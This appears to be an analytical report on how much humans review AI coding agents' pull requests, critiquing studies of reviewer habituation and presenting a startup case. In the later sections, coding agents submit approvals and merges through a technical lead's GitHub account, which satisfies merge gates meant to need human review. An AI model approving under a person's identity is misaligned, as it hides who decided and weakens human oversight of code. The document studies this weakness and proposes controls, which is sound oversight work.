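Someone other than the person who started the work joined the discussion in 25.4% of agent pull requests, compared with 48.0% of human ones. This difference holds whether we call the person who launched the agent an author or a reviewer, because it depends only on whether anyone else took part. Projects' habits vary too much to rely on an average alone, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the two groups within each of 1,553 projects. People who launched agents were still more often the only ones in the discussion than human authors were. The evidence comes from a single study, though, and we don't know how well it identified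 the people behind bot accounts.

In the shared repositories, software also wrote a larger share of the comments on agent pull requests (72%) than on human ones (56%). The difference in steering is much larger, and the few errors in Duma and colleagues' classification couldn't explain it. A team that uses comment counts to compare agent and human pull requests should therefore count people's comments separately from software's, and report commands as their own category.

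Agent pull requests usually merge sooner. Agarwal and colleagues found this in every month, both across all pull requests and for the typical project. The size of the difference is much less certain. In the Python study, it was statistically significant but negligible overall, and there was no detectable difference for Claude Code. Faster merging is weak evidence of less review, because pull requests usually spend most of the time before a merge waiting.

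The amount of review differs more consistently among agents than between agents and people. Codex's pull requests drew the least human involvement by several measures. Among the merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, reviewers' feedback or commits had changed the code in 29 of Copilot's 49, but in only one of Codex's 167. Codex's users often correct its code before the pull request exists, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that people checked it less carefully.

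The fall in merges without review is well supported for Agarwal and colleagues' repositories up to February 2026, but the merge data show only whether people took part, not how much they read. Reviewers could look at nearly all of a project's agent pull requests while spending less and less time on them.

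## Whether reviewers check agent code less as they see more of it

Someone who has approved fifty good pull requests from an agent may read the next one less closely, an effect called habituation. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it by following individual reviewers in AIDev. As reviewers gained experience with agent pull requests, they approved more often and commented less. The rise in approvals is probably real, but it has several possible causes besides carelessness, and the higher approval rate could itself account for most of the fall in comments.

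### Early and late reviews

The study covers the 400 people who reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. They submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months, a median of 17 each. The researchers split each person's history at its midpoint and compared the two halves. They also sorted the reviews into ten equal groups, or deciles, from reviewers' first reviews to their latest.

| Measure | Compared | Earlier | Later |
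|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approve | First and last decile | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | First and last decile | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | First and last decile | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

From the first half to the second, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving. In a test that compared each reviewer with themselves, the probability of such a consistent shift arising by chance was under one in a million.

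The rise of 14.5 percentage points from the first decile to the last is mostly the same trend as the 6.7-point rise between halves, measured over a longer distance. The midpoints of the two halves are five deciles apart, while the first and last deciles are nine apart. A steady rise of 6.7 points between halves would give about 12 points between the first and last deciles (6.7 × 9 ÷ 5).

The deciles may also contain different people. According to the paper, the researchers pooled all the reviews and ordered them by their number in each reviewer's history. If they used the raw numbers, the last decile contains only people with long histories. If occasional reviewers always approved 25% of the time and frequent ones 45%, a first decile drawn equally from both would have an approval rate of 35% and the last would have 45%, even though nobody had changed. Comparing halves avoids this problem,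 so 6.7 points is the safer estimate.

### Comments that count against approval

The approval rate here is the share of all review events that are approvals, so a review that only comments counts as a non-approval. Comment-only reviews made up 61% of the first decile and 52% of the last.

Suppose jonas-p comments on an agent's pull request in three separate reviews and then approves it. One of his four reviews is an approval, so his approval rate for that pull request is 25%. On the next one he comments once and then approves, so the rate is 50%. The second pull request may have needed fewer corrections. He may also have learned to give the agent better instructions at the start, and so need fewer comments to steer it.

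This matters most for Copilot, whose pull requests received 4.94 reviews each in a sample from AIDev, against 1.39 for Codex, according to Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*. Copilot is also the only agent for which Yu and colleagues found a clear shift:

| Agent | Reviewers | Change in approval rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 points | +5.8 to +12.3 |
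| Devin | 95 | +3.8 points | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 points | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 points | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Pinna and colleagues found that the share of Copilot's pull requests that were merged stayed roughly stable over the 11 weeks their Copilot data covers. That share should have grown if reviewers had been letting more bad code through. Fewer rounds of comments per pull request would fit both results. The evidence is weak because the weekly figures combine newcomers with experienced reviewers.

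With comment-only reviews left out, approvals still rose from 71% of reviews in the first decile (27.9 ÷ 39.1) to 88% in the last (42.4 ÷ 48.0). This ratio still depends on the number of review rounds, because a reviewer who requests changes often approves later. Counting only each reviewer's final verdict on each pull request would solve this problem.

### Why comments would fall anyway

Yu and colleagues consider the 22% fall in inline comments their best evidence of habituation. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.556. But people usually write less when they approve than when they object, so more approvals mean fewer comments per review even if reviewers read just as carefully.

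The paper doesn't give comment counts by verdict, but we can work out how large this effect might be. Suppose approvals never come with inline comments. In the first decile, the other 72.1% of reviews would then average 1.01 ÷ 0.721 = 1.40 comments. If they still averaged 1.40 in the last decile, where they make up 57.6% of reviews, the overall average would be:

0.576 × 1.40 = 0.81 comments per review

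The observed figure was 0.79, so the change in verdicts could explain nearly the whole fall. If approvals averaged 0.3 comments instead, the change in verdicts would explain about two-thirds of the fall. One would also expect this effect to produce the correlation. A fall in comments among approvals alone, on changes of similar size, would be better evidence that reviewers had stopped looking for problems.

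### The four controls

Approvals might have risen for everyone between January and July 2025, whatever their experience. To separate the effect of experience from that of date, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each reviewer, estimating how the odds of approval varied with the number of earlier reviews and with the date. They could do this for 343 of the 400 reviewers, because the other 57 had always or never approved. The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for date, and the researchers concluded that experience drives the trend.

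However, one person's review count and the date rise together, so 17 reviews can barely separate their effects. The date coefficient also isn't negligible if it applies per day, as the description implies. Over 100 days it would halve the odds of approval (e^−0.7 = 0.5), while 16 more reviews would multiply them by 5.8 (e^1.76). The actual odds rose by only about a third from the first half to the second. Large estimates with opposite signs are a common sign that predictors are too closely correlated.

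**Change size.** The median agent pull request didn't shrink over the period, so smaller changes don't explain the increase in approvals. The type of task can also affect acceptance. Pinna and colleagues found that 82.1% of documentation changes merged, compared with 66.1% of new features. But Devin and Copilot moved towards features over time, which should have made their work harder to approve, so a shift to easier tasks is unlikely to explain the increase for those two agents.

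If one agent had improved, approval rates should have risen mainly for that agent. Among 108 people who reviewed more than one agent, approval rates rose by similar amounts on average for Copilot (9.8 percentage points), Codex (9.4) and Devin (8.7), but fell by 10.3 points for Cursor in a tiny sample. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but all four agents were updated during 2025, and a general improvement in the agents would produce the same pattern. Almost nobody had reviewed two agents often enough for a direct comparison within one person.

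The researchers also downloaded 11,415 reviews of human pull requests from the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved agents' work less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By July, the approval rate for agents had risen to 41.7%. The rate for people fell to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, when there were only 207 reviews. The researchers infer that reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

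The mix of agents changed too much for this comparison to show whether reviewers check agent code less as they see more of it. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, Devin was the only agent in January, and Codex, Copilot and Cursor all first appeared in May. The agent trend therefore starts with Devin alone and ends with a mix of agents.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, used a different comparison group and reached the opposite conclusion. The study followed 669 developers before and after they adopted agents, and compared the changes with those among 228 developers in repositories without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, which Awan attributes to wider changes in software development. The study measured the effect of adopting agents, not of repeatedly reviewing agent pull requests, so repetition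 could still have a small additional effect. But it is good evidence that not every decline in review is a response to agent code.

### Better code, justified trust or too much work

Reviewers may be approving more agent pull requests because the code has improved. The share of Devin's pull requests that merged rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, which either better code or more lenient review could explain. Telling the two explanations apart requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reviewer's decision, such as verified fixes after the merge. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such measure.

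Reviewers may also have started out too suspicious of agent code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, where reviewers approve plausible code without enough scrutiny, from under-reliance, where they reject useful code despite good evidence. A rising approval rate could mean more over-reliance or less under-reliance. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had rationally learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect just as closely. This may not hold, because reviewers with good reason to expect fewer problems also have good reason to spend less time looking for them.

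How much a reviewer should trust an agent's code depends on how much they have learned about its defect rate. If 20 agent pull requests in a row turn out to have no defects, the true defect rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 in a row would have no defects about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). A reviewer who never hears about later bugs has even less evidence.

Experienced users may also supervise agents differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent act without asking first, but also interrupted it more often. A rising approval rate alone would not show the increase in interruptions.

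Workload is a particularly plausible explanation. At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but their silent approvals roughly doubled. If a reviewer goes from three commented reviews and three silent approvals a month to three and six, the silent share rises from 50% to 67% and comments per review fall by a third, even though the reviewer comments on as many pull requests as before.

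This kind of pressure doesn't necessarily affect agent code more than other code. At the same company, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after controlling for size. Agarwal and colleagues also used 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory that reviewers skim when their workload is heavy and are less careful when code looks polished. The theory is useful for deciding what to measure, but it reflects what practitioners believe and has not been tested.

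The rise in latency from 3.9 to 13.5 hours is consistent with a growing backlog. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers spent less time actively reading, but latency doesn't measure reading time. Latency also includes all the time since the pull request opened, so a third review will normally have a longer latency than a first one.

None of this rules out habituation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which people reviewed requests to run single commands. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

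### What the comments' language shows

Reviewers who are losing interest might write vaguer or more repetitive comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) examined 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers and found no such decline on four common measures.

| Measure | What it captures | First decile | Last decile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Variety of vocabulary | 38.0 | 39.3 |
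| Shannon entropy | Unpredictability of the words, in bits per word | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| Technical specificity | Code names, file paths and line references, relative to length | 0.075 | 0.076 |
| Constructive specificity | Share with a word such as "rename", a question mark or a block of code | 0.733 | 0.707 |

Comments also stayed about the same length, averaging 17.6 words in the first decile and 17.5 in the last, so reviewers wrote less because they left fewer comments. Multiplying comments per review by words per comment gives 1.01 × 17.6 = 17.8 words per review in the first decile and 0.79 × 17.5 = 13.8 in the last, close to the 18.6 and 13.5 that the June paper reports.

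If the language of review comments hasn't changed, that is only weak evidence that reviewers are reading as carefully as before. A reviewer might comment carefully on one pull request and then approve the next nine without reading them. His comments would look as good as ever, because the nine approvals contain no text to analyse.

#### Embeddings and the shuffle test

The follow-up did find a change when it used sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, 384 here, that a language model produces for a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "this retry can charge the card twice" should be close to "a second attempt may bill the customer again", although they share few words.

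To see whether a reviewer's comments had changed, the researchers used a permutation test:

1. They averaged the embeddings of the reviewer's earlier comments and those of the later comments, then measured the distance between the two averages.
2. They shuffled the same reviewer's comments into random order, split them again and measured the new distance.
3. They compared the real distance with the shuffled one across 342 reviewers.

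Any two small sets of comments differ somewhat, so even the shuffled distance averaged 0.330. The real distance averaged 0.444. Reviewers' comments had changed more than random order would explain, but the changes had no common direction, and comments as a whole stayed close to those in the first decile.

A change in subject could produce this result without any loss of care. If jonas-p reviews payment code in spring and translation files in summer, his later comments will differ from his earlier ones even if he reads just as closely. The shuffle also exaggerates the difference. Comments on one pull request tend to concern the same thing, and shuffling spreads them over both halves, while chronological order usually keeps them in one. Shuffling whole pull requests instead of single comments would fix this.

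#### A classifier for early and late

The researchers then trained a classifier on windows of five consecutive comments. It used three embedding statistics, mostly measuring how similar a window was to the reviewer's first one, to predict whether the window came from the earlier or later half of that person's comments. The paper calls this a habituation classifier, but its labels depend only on a window's position, so they would be the same for a reviewer who never became less careful.

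It isn't very accurate at this task either. The paper scores it by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Because 55% of the windows are late, a program that always answers "late" does well. For every 100 windows, the results are roughly:

| Result | Always "late" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Late windows identified, out of 55 | 55 | 49 |
| Early windows identified, out of 45 | 0 | 17 |
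| Precision | 55% | 64% |
| Recall | 100% | 88% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The classifier learns something, since it gets 66 windows right instead of 55, but some of that success may come from overlap between windows. If each window starts one comment after the last, a reviewer's second window shares four of its five comments with the first, so the two will look similar. Up to five windows per reviewer contain at least one comment from the first window. With 237 reviewers, that is up to 1,185 windows, and the classifier correctly identified only about 1,400 early windows in total.

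Yu and colleagues recommend embedding distance for monitoring habituation. It could help a team find reviewers whose comments have changed, but someone would have to read the reviews to tell whether they had become worse. It also wouldn't give much early warning, because approval rates tended to shift before technical specificity did, with little sign of the reverse.

### Less scrutiny and more coverage

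Agarwal and colleagues describe their own finding, that far fewer agent pull requests now merge without human review, as running opposite to the June study. The periods overlap by only a few months, and more changes can get a review while each review becomes shallower. Both trends could occur in one project, as in this invented example:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged agent pull requests | 100 | 100 |
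| Reviewed by a person | 50 | 88 |
| Average reading time for each one reviewed | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Total reading time | 1,000 minutes | 1,056 minutes |

The typical review is 40% shorter, but reviewers spend slightly more time on agent code overall and look at many more of the changes. This is an improvement if reviewing the 38 additional pull requests is more useful than spending eight more minutes on each of the original 50.

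A new rule requiring an approval for every merge could cause both trends by itself. People who used to merge without review may begin clicking "approve" instead. Coverage would then rise, approvals would make up more of the reviews, and comments per review would fall, even though nobody reads less than before.

If new reviewers keep joining a project, its average number of comments may also stay the same even as each reviewer comments less over time. This might help explain why *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found a fairly stable number of comments per agent pull request over time, though its counts may include bots.

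### Dashboards, rotation and audits of long runs

Yu and colleagues suggest three responses, starting with dashboards that show reviewers how their own approval rates have changed alongside data on later defects. The defect data is essential because a rising approval rate is a problem only if the code hasn't improved. But the dashboards would be more useful for whole teams, since most people review too little for a personal trend to mean much. Someone with 17 reviews whose underlying approval rate stays at one third has roughly a 30% chance of showing a rate at least ten points higher in the second half. Reliably detecting a rise from 30.1% to 36.8% in one person would take about 770 reviews in each half, and only 52 of the 400 reviewers had at least 50 in total.

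Rotating reviewers would stop one person from reviewing most of an agent's work. This should help if repetition dulls attention, but if the problem is workload, it will help only if the new reviewers have more time. Rotation may also make review comments less useful, since Bosu and colleagues found that people who have reviewed a file before tend to leave more useful comments. A team could rotate reviewers among those who know the code, and assign them at random so that it can later compare how many defects fresh and experienced reviewers let through.

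The third suggestion is a streak audit, in which a second person inspects the code after a reviewer has approved many pull requests in a row. The result depends on which reviews count as breaking a streak. If comment-only reviews break it, a reviewer at the last decile's approval rate of 42.4% would approve ten in a row less than once in 5,000 sets of ten reviews. If only requests for changes break it, the approval rate is 88% and long streaks are common. At a constant 88%, a reviewer would average nearly two streaks of 20 or more over 200 approvals and requests for changes.

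A streak of approvals with no requested changes is a reason to look at the code, but it isn't evidence against the reviewer. Reviewers can also easily avoid a streak by asking for one trivial change every few weeks. The team should also audit a random sample of other approvals for similar changes, without telling the second reader which approvals came from a streak. If the second reader finds missed problems in 8% of the streak approvals and 7% of the others, streaks are of little use for choosing what to audit. Rates of 20% and 7% in a reasonably large sample would justify auditing streak approvals first.

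## Approvals that agents submit through human accounts

A pattern in a reviewer's approvals is evidence about that reviewer only if they gave the approvals themselves. If jonas-p has logged in to GitHub's command-line tool on his laptop and lets a coding agent run commands there, the agent can approve mara-w's pull request with a single command. GitHub then stores an ordinary approval by jonas-p.

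The measures in the earlier sections would then at least partly reflect the agent's behavior. Time to approval would depend on when the agent ran, and comment density would depend on how much text it produced. Reviews per day would depend on how many agents jonas-p had running. Filtering out bot accounts wouldn't remove these reviews.

### The Bashi AI case

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software, and works there with two software engineers. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a company protects its clients' data. SOC 2 doesn't require a second person to approve each change, but the company chose to use GitHub approvals as evidence that it controlled its changes. Manji's coding agents used Manji's GitHub account. One of them reviewed the engineers' pull requests, checked that the tests had passed and submitted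 the approvals.

The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. To identify the agents' actions, Manji searched saved agent session transcripts for commands that approve or merge, then matched each command to a GitHub event within the next ten minutes, or within four hours for scripts that wait for tests. A hand check of 15 matched approvals found no errors, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 18%.

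From 28 September, the lead's account approved 86 pull requests by the engineers, and an agent had submitted the approval for every one. Agents had also issued or scheduled at least 286 of the account's 317 merges. In the final period, from 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch had a valid approval from an account other than the author's, leaving aside automatic library updates. These are the accounts behind them:

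| Account that gave the only valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | The lead's, used by agents | 185 |
| An engineer's | An engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, with agent markers | 57 |
| The lead's, used by an agent | An engineer's, without agent markers | 14 |

The last two rows total 71 merges (27%) in which agents submitted all the approvals. In 57 of them, the code also showed signs of agent work, so agents may have done most of both the coding and the reviewing in what looks like a review between two people.

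Some of the 71 approvals may reflect human judgment. Manji made some of the decisions behind the lead account's approvals and told an agent to submit them, but left others to agents instructed to look hard for problems. Nobody recorded which were which, so Manji may have read and accepted many of the 71 changes, or very few.

Some of the other 192 merges may not rest on human decisions either. The transcripts came only from Manji's machine, so they can't show whether agents also submitted approvals through the engineers' accounts. If the matching is right, at least 71 merges rested on agent-submitted approvals, but that figure isn't an estimate of how many changes no person judged.

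The data come from one repository at one small company, and the final period lasted two weeks. Manji also directed the agents, had administrator rights and chose which incidents to record. The main result is still fairly credible, because it exposes a weakness in Manji's own approvals and comes from matching two sets of records. The claim that a person made some of the decisions is weaker because it relies on Manji's own account. We can infer little about other companies from the 27% figure, but the same ambiguity can arise wherever agents use people's credentials.

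By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 merges had reached the live product, which matters for the audit. Manji expects an auditor to attribute the approvals on those merges to the technical lead, and plans to disclose how agents submitted them. No auditor had yet assessed the evidence.

### Checking the merged revision

Manji's automatic check of approvals and test runs works in four steps:

1. Find the last commit in the pull request, the author's account and the time of the merge.
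2. Look for an approval of that commit, submitted before the merge by another account. Ignore approvals that GitHub has dismissed or that the same reviewer has replaced with a later review.
3. Collect every run of the required test on that commit that started before the merge, and take the latest. It must have finished successfully before the merge.
4. Pass the merge only if it has both the approval and the test.

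The script has to request every test run, because GitHub returns only the latest by default and a rerun could hide an earlier failure. Checking all 786 pull requests takes about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a company could run the script regularly.

The next table applies the check to variations of the double-charging fix. In the original version, the test passed on the third commit at 15:05, jonas-p approved it at 15:20, and mara-w merged at 15:24.

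| Variation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Approval and test both apply to the merged commit |
| mara-w adds a fourth commit at 15:22 | Fail | The approval applies to the third commit |
| Someone reruns the test from 15:23 to 15:26 | Fail | The latest run was unfinished at the merge |
| jonas-p approves at 15:30 | Fail | The approval came after the merge |
| jonas-p approves without reading the code | Pass | The check doesn't use reading time |
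| An agent approves through jonas-p's account | Pass | The approval comes from a different account than mara-w's |

At Bashi AI, 103 of 391 merges passed in the first period, when administrators could still merge without approval. The share rose to 41 of 59 in a short transition period and to 267 of 273 in the final one. GitHub's rules did not apply to every merge in the last two periods.

A company can use the check to confirm that its merge gate worked, without relying on the gate. This is useful to an auditor, but a 100% pass rate doesn't show that anyone reviewed the code well, because the check uses only accounts, commits, results and times.

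The approval that satisfies the check may be the least informative about how much work went into the review. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because a later commit had changed the code under review or brought the branch up to date. Reviewers approved 83 of those pull requests again before the merge. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged diff as "close to zero effort". If that engineer spent an hour reviewing the first revision and five seconds re-approving the last, the check would count only the last approval.

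### What one approval can contain

Manji also asked the two engineers how they review. One rated themselves 3 out of 5 for reading and understanding every changed line of agent-built pull requests, and the other 4.

The first engineer has review agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks their findings, often against real data, and decides whether to approve. A single approval can therefore combine an agent's review with a person's check and decision, but GitHub stores only the approval.

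It's debatable whether such an approval is a rubber stamp. The engineer may not have read every line, but someone who tries the code on real data may learn more about whether it works than someone who reads the whole diff. In one case, a test that had passed in the automated run failed three of the five times the engineer ran it. Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. However, a person who checks only the agent's findings can miss the problems the agent missed.

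These answers come from two engineers, so they illustrate what an approval can contain but don't show what is typical. Their manager asked the questions, so the engineers may have been reluctant to admit to careless reviews.

Agent-drafted text can make an approval especially hard to interpret. On 14 October, an engineer approved eight related pull requests, totaling 1,325 lines, in ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. If the engineer did all the reading in those ten minutes, the review rate was about 8,000 lines per hour, far above any recommended limit. A rule that flags approvals without comments would miss all eight, while a rule based on speed might flag them even if the engineer had properly checked the agents' findings beforehand.

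### Approvals with conditions

The first engineer also approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". In each case, the precondition was a fix to code that could treat an incorrect figure as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both pull requests before anyone made the fixes. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to fix one of them.

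GitHub's merge gate uses the state of a review, not its text. If jonas-p approves a pull request with the comment "Approved, but first check whether the original payment went through," mara-w, or an agent using her account, can merge it without checking. Measures based on comments would probably, and rightly, credit jonas-p with a careful review, but the payment bug would still reach customers.

He could make the condition binding by requesting changes instead. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, a request for changes from someone with write access blocks the merge until the same person approves, in repositories that require pull requests. An analyst could look for past cases by searching approval texts for words such as "precondition", "once" or "before merging", then checking whether the requested change came before the merge. The search would miss conditions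 given in conversation.

### AI reviewers whose approvals count

AI tools can also approve changes through their own accounts. These approvals are easier to detect, but an analyst still needs to know whether they could satisfy the merge gate.

The problem is older than today's coding agents. In January 2022, GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that stops Actions, its service for running automated scripts, from approving pull requests. Without it, a user could have a script supply the required approval. Approvals from Actions still counted by default, to avoid breaking existing workflows.

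Since 1 September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, has been able to approve pull requests. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but this assessment alone doesn't count towards the merge requirements. Administrators can separately allow Copilot to submit approvals that do count, which is off by default, and can limit them to certain files. According to GitHub's documentation, an enabled Copilot approval satisfies the required-approval rule just as a teammate's does, and new commits cancel it. GitHub still advises users to add a human review.

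Manji's check accepts any account other than the author's, so a Copilot approval could satisfy it. An analyst who wants evidence of human approval has to exclude Copilot. This became easier in November, when GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced data fields that identify Copilot's reviews and comments, but those fields don't identify an agent that uses jonas-p's login.

GitHub has stricter rules for the Copilot agent that writes code. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), which maps who is responsible for each step of agent work, notes that this agent cannot approve or merge a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who requested the work can't supply the required approval either. These rules depend on knowing which agent did the work and who requested it, so they can't stop a different agent from approving through a colleague's account.

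Anthropic's competing product, Claude Approvals, lets a team decide how many people must approve changes to each part of a repository and where Claude may approve. It is part of Claude Ship, whose beta launch Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, reported in November. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* warns about several ways in which a change can merge without anyone but its author having looked at it:

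- If the policy asks for one person, the author can be that person.
- If it asks for nobody, a bot's pull request can merge without any person having seen it.
- If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can satisfy the requirement.

A policy that lets Claude approve pull requests doesn't automatically start a code review, so Claude can approve a change that neither a person nor an AI tool has reviewed. A team can prevent this by allowing Claude to approve a change only after the separate review tool has passed it.

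The Claude Code team deliberately uses less human review for changes it considers safe. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes how the team uses an AI classifier to decide whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

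This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that reducing human review was harmless. The team also used automated tests, security reviews and gradual releases, so the revert rate might have fallen further with more human review. If merges had doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would still have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

### Separate identities and a record of who decided

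Manji proposes giving agents their own GitHub identities, so that people and agents no longer share an account. This would make agent approvals visible but wouldn't stop them from counting, because the GitHub permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. A team would therefore have to reserve the required approval for people:

1. List only people in the code-owners file, which specifies who is responsible for each part of the repository.
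2. Require a code owner's approval before every merge, and make sure that the file covers the whole repository.
3. Let agents open, review and merge pull requests, but allow only people to change the protection rules.
4. Keep the code owners' credentials where agents can't use them.

Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, gives similar advice. It points out that any one of a file's listed owners can supply the required approval. A single agent on the list could therefore defeat the rule. Step 4 is just as important, because an agent with jonas-p's credentials could still approve as a code owner.

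Manji also suggests recording which agent session submitted each review and who made the decision. A session number would help someone find the transcript, but wouldn't show whether a person had agreed. An agent could write "approved on jonas-p's instructions" whether or not he had given any. Manji therefore argues that the record of a decision must come through a channel that agents can't use. The simplest option is for jonas-p to submit the approval himself from an account that no agent can access.

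Bashi AI had not tested these changes by the end of the study, and its agents were still using the lead's account three days later. Even if the changes work, they will only identify who made each decision, without measuring how carefully that person examined the code.

To learn more about the review itself, Manji recommends regularly asking reviewers what they read and what they leave to tools. A team should also agree on what an approval means. For example, it could let reviewers state whether they read the whole diff, checked an agent's findings or tested the change themselves. These statements would be self-reported, but the team could spot-check them.
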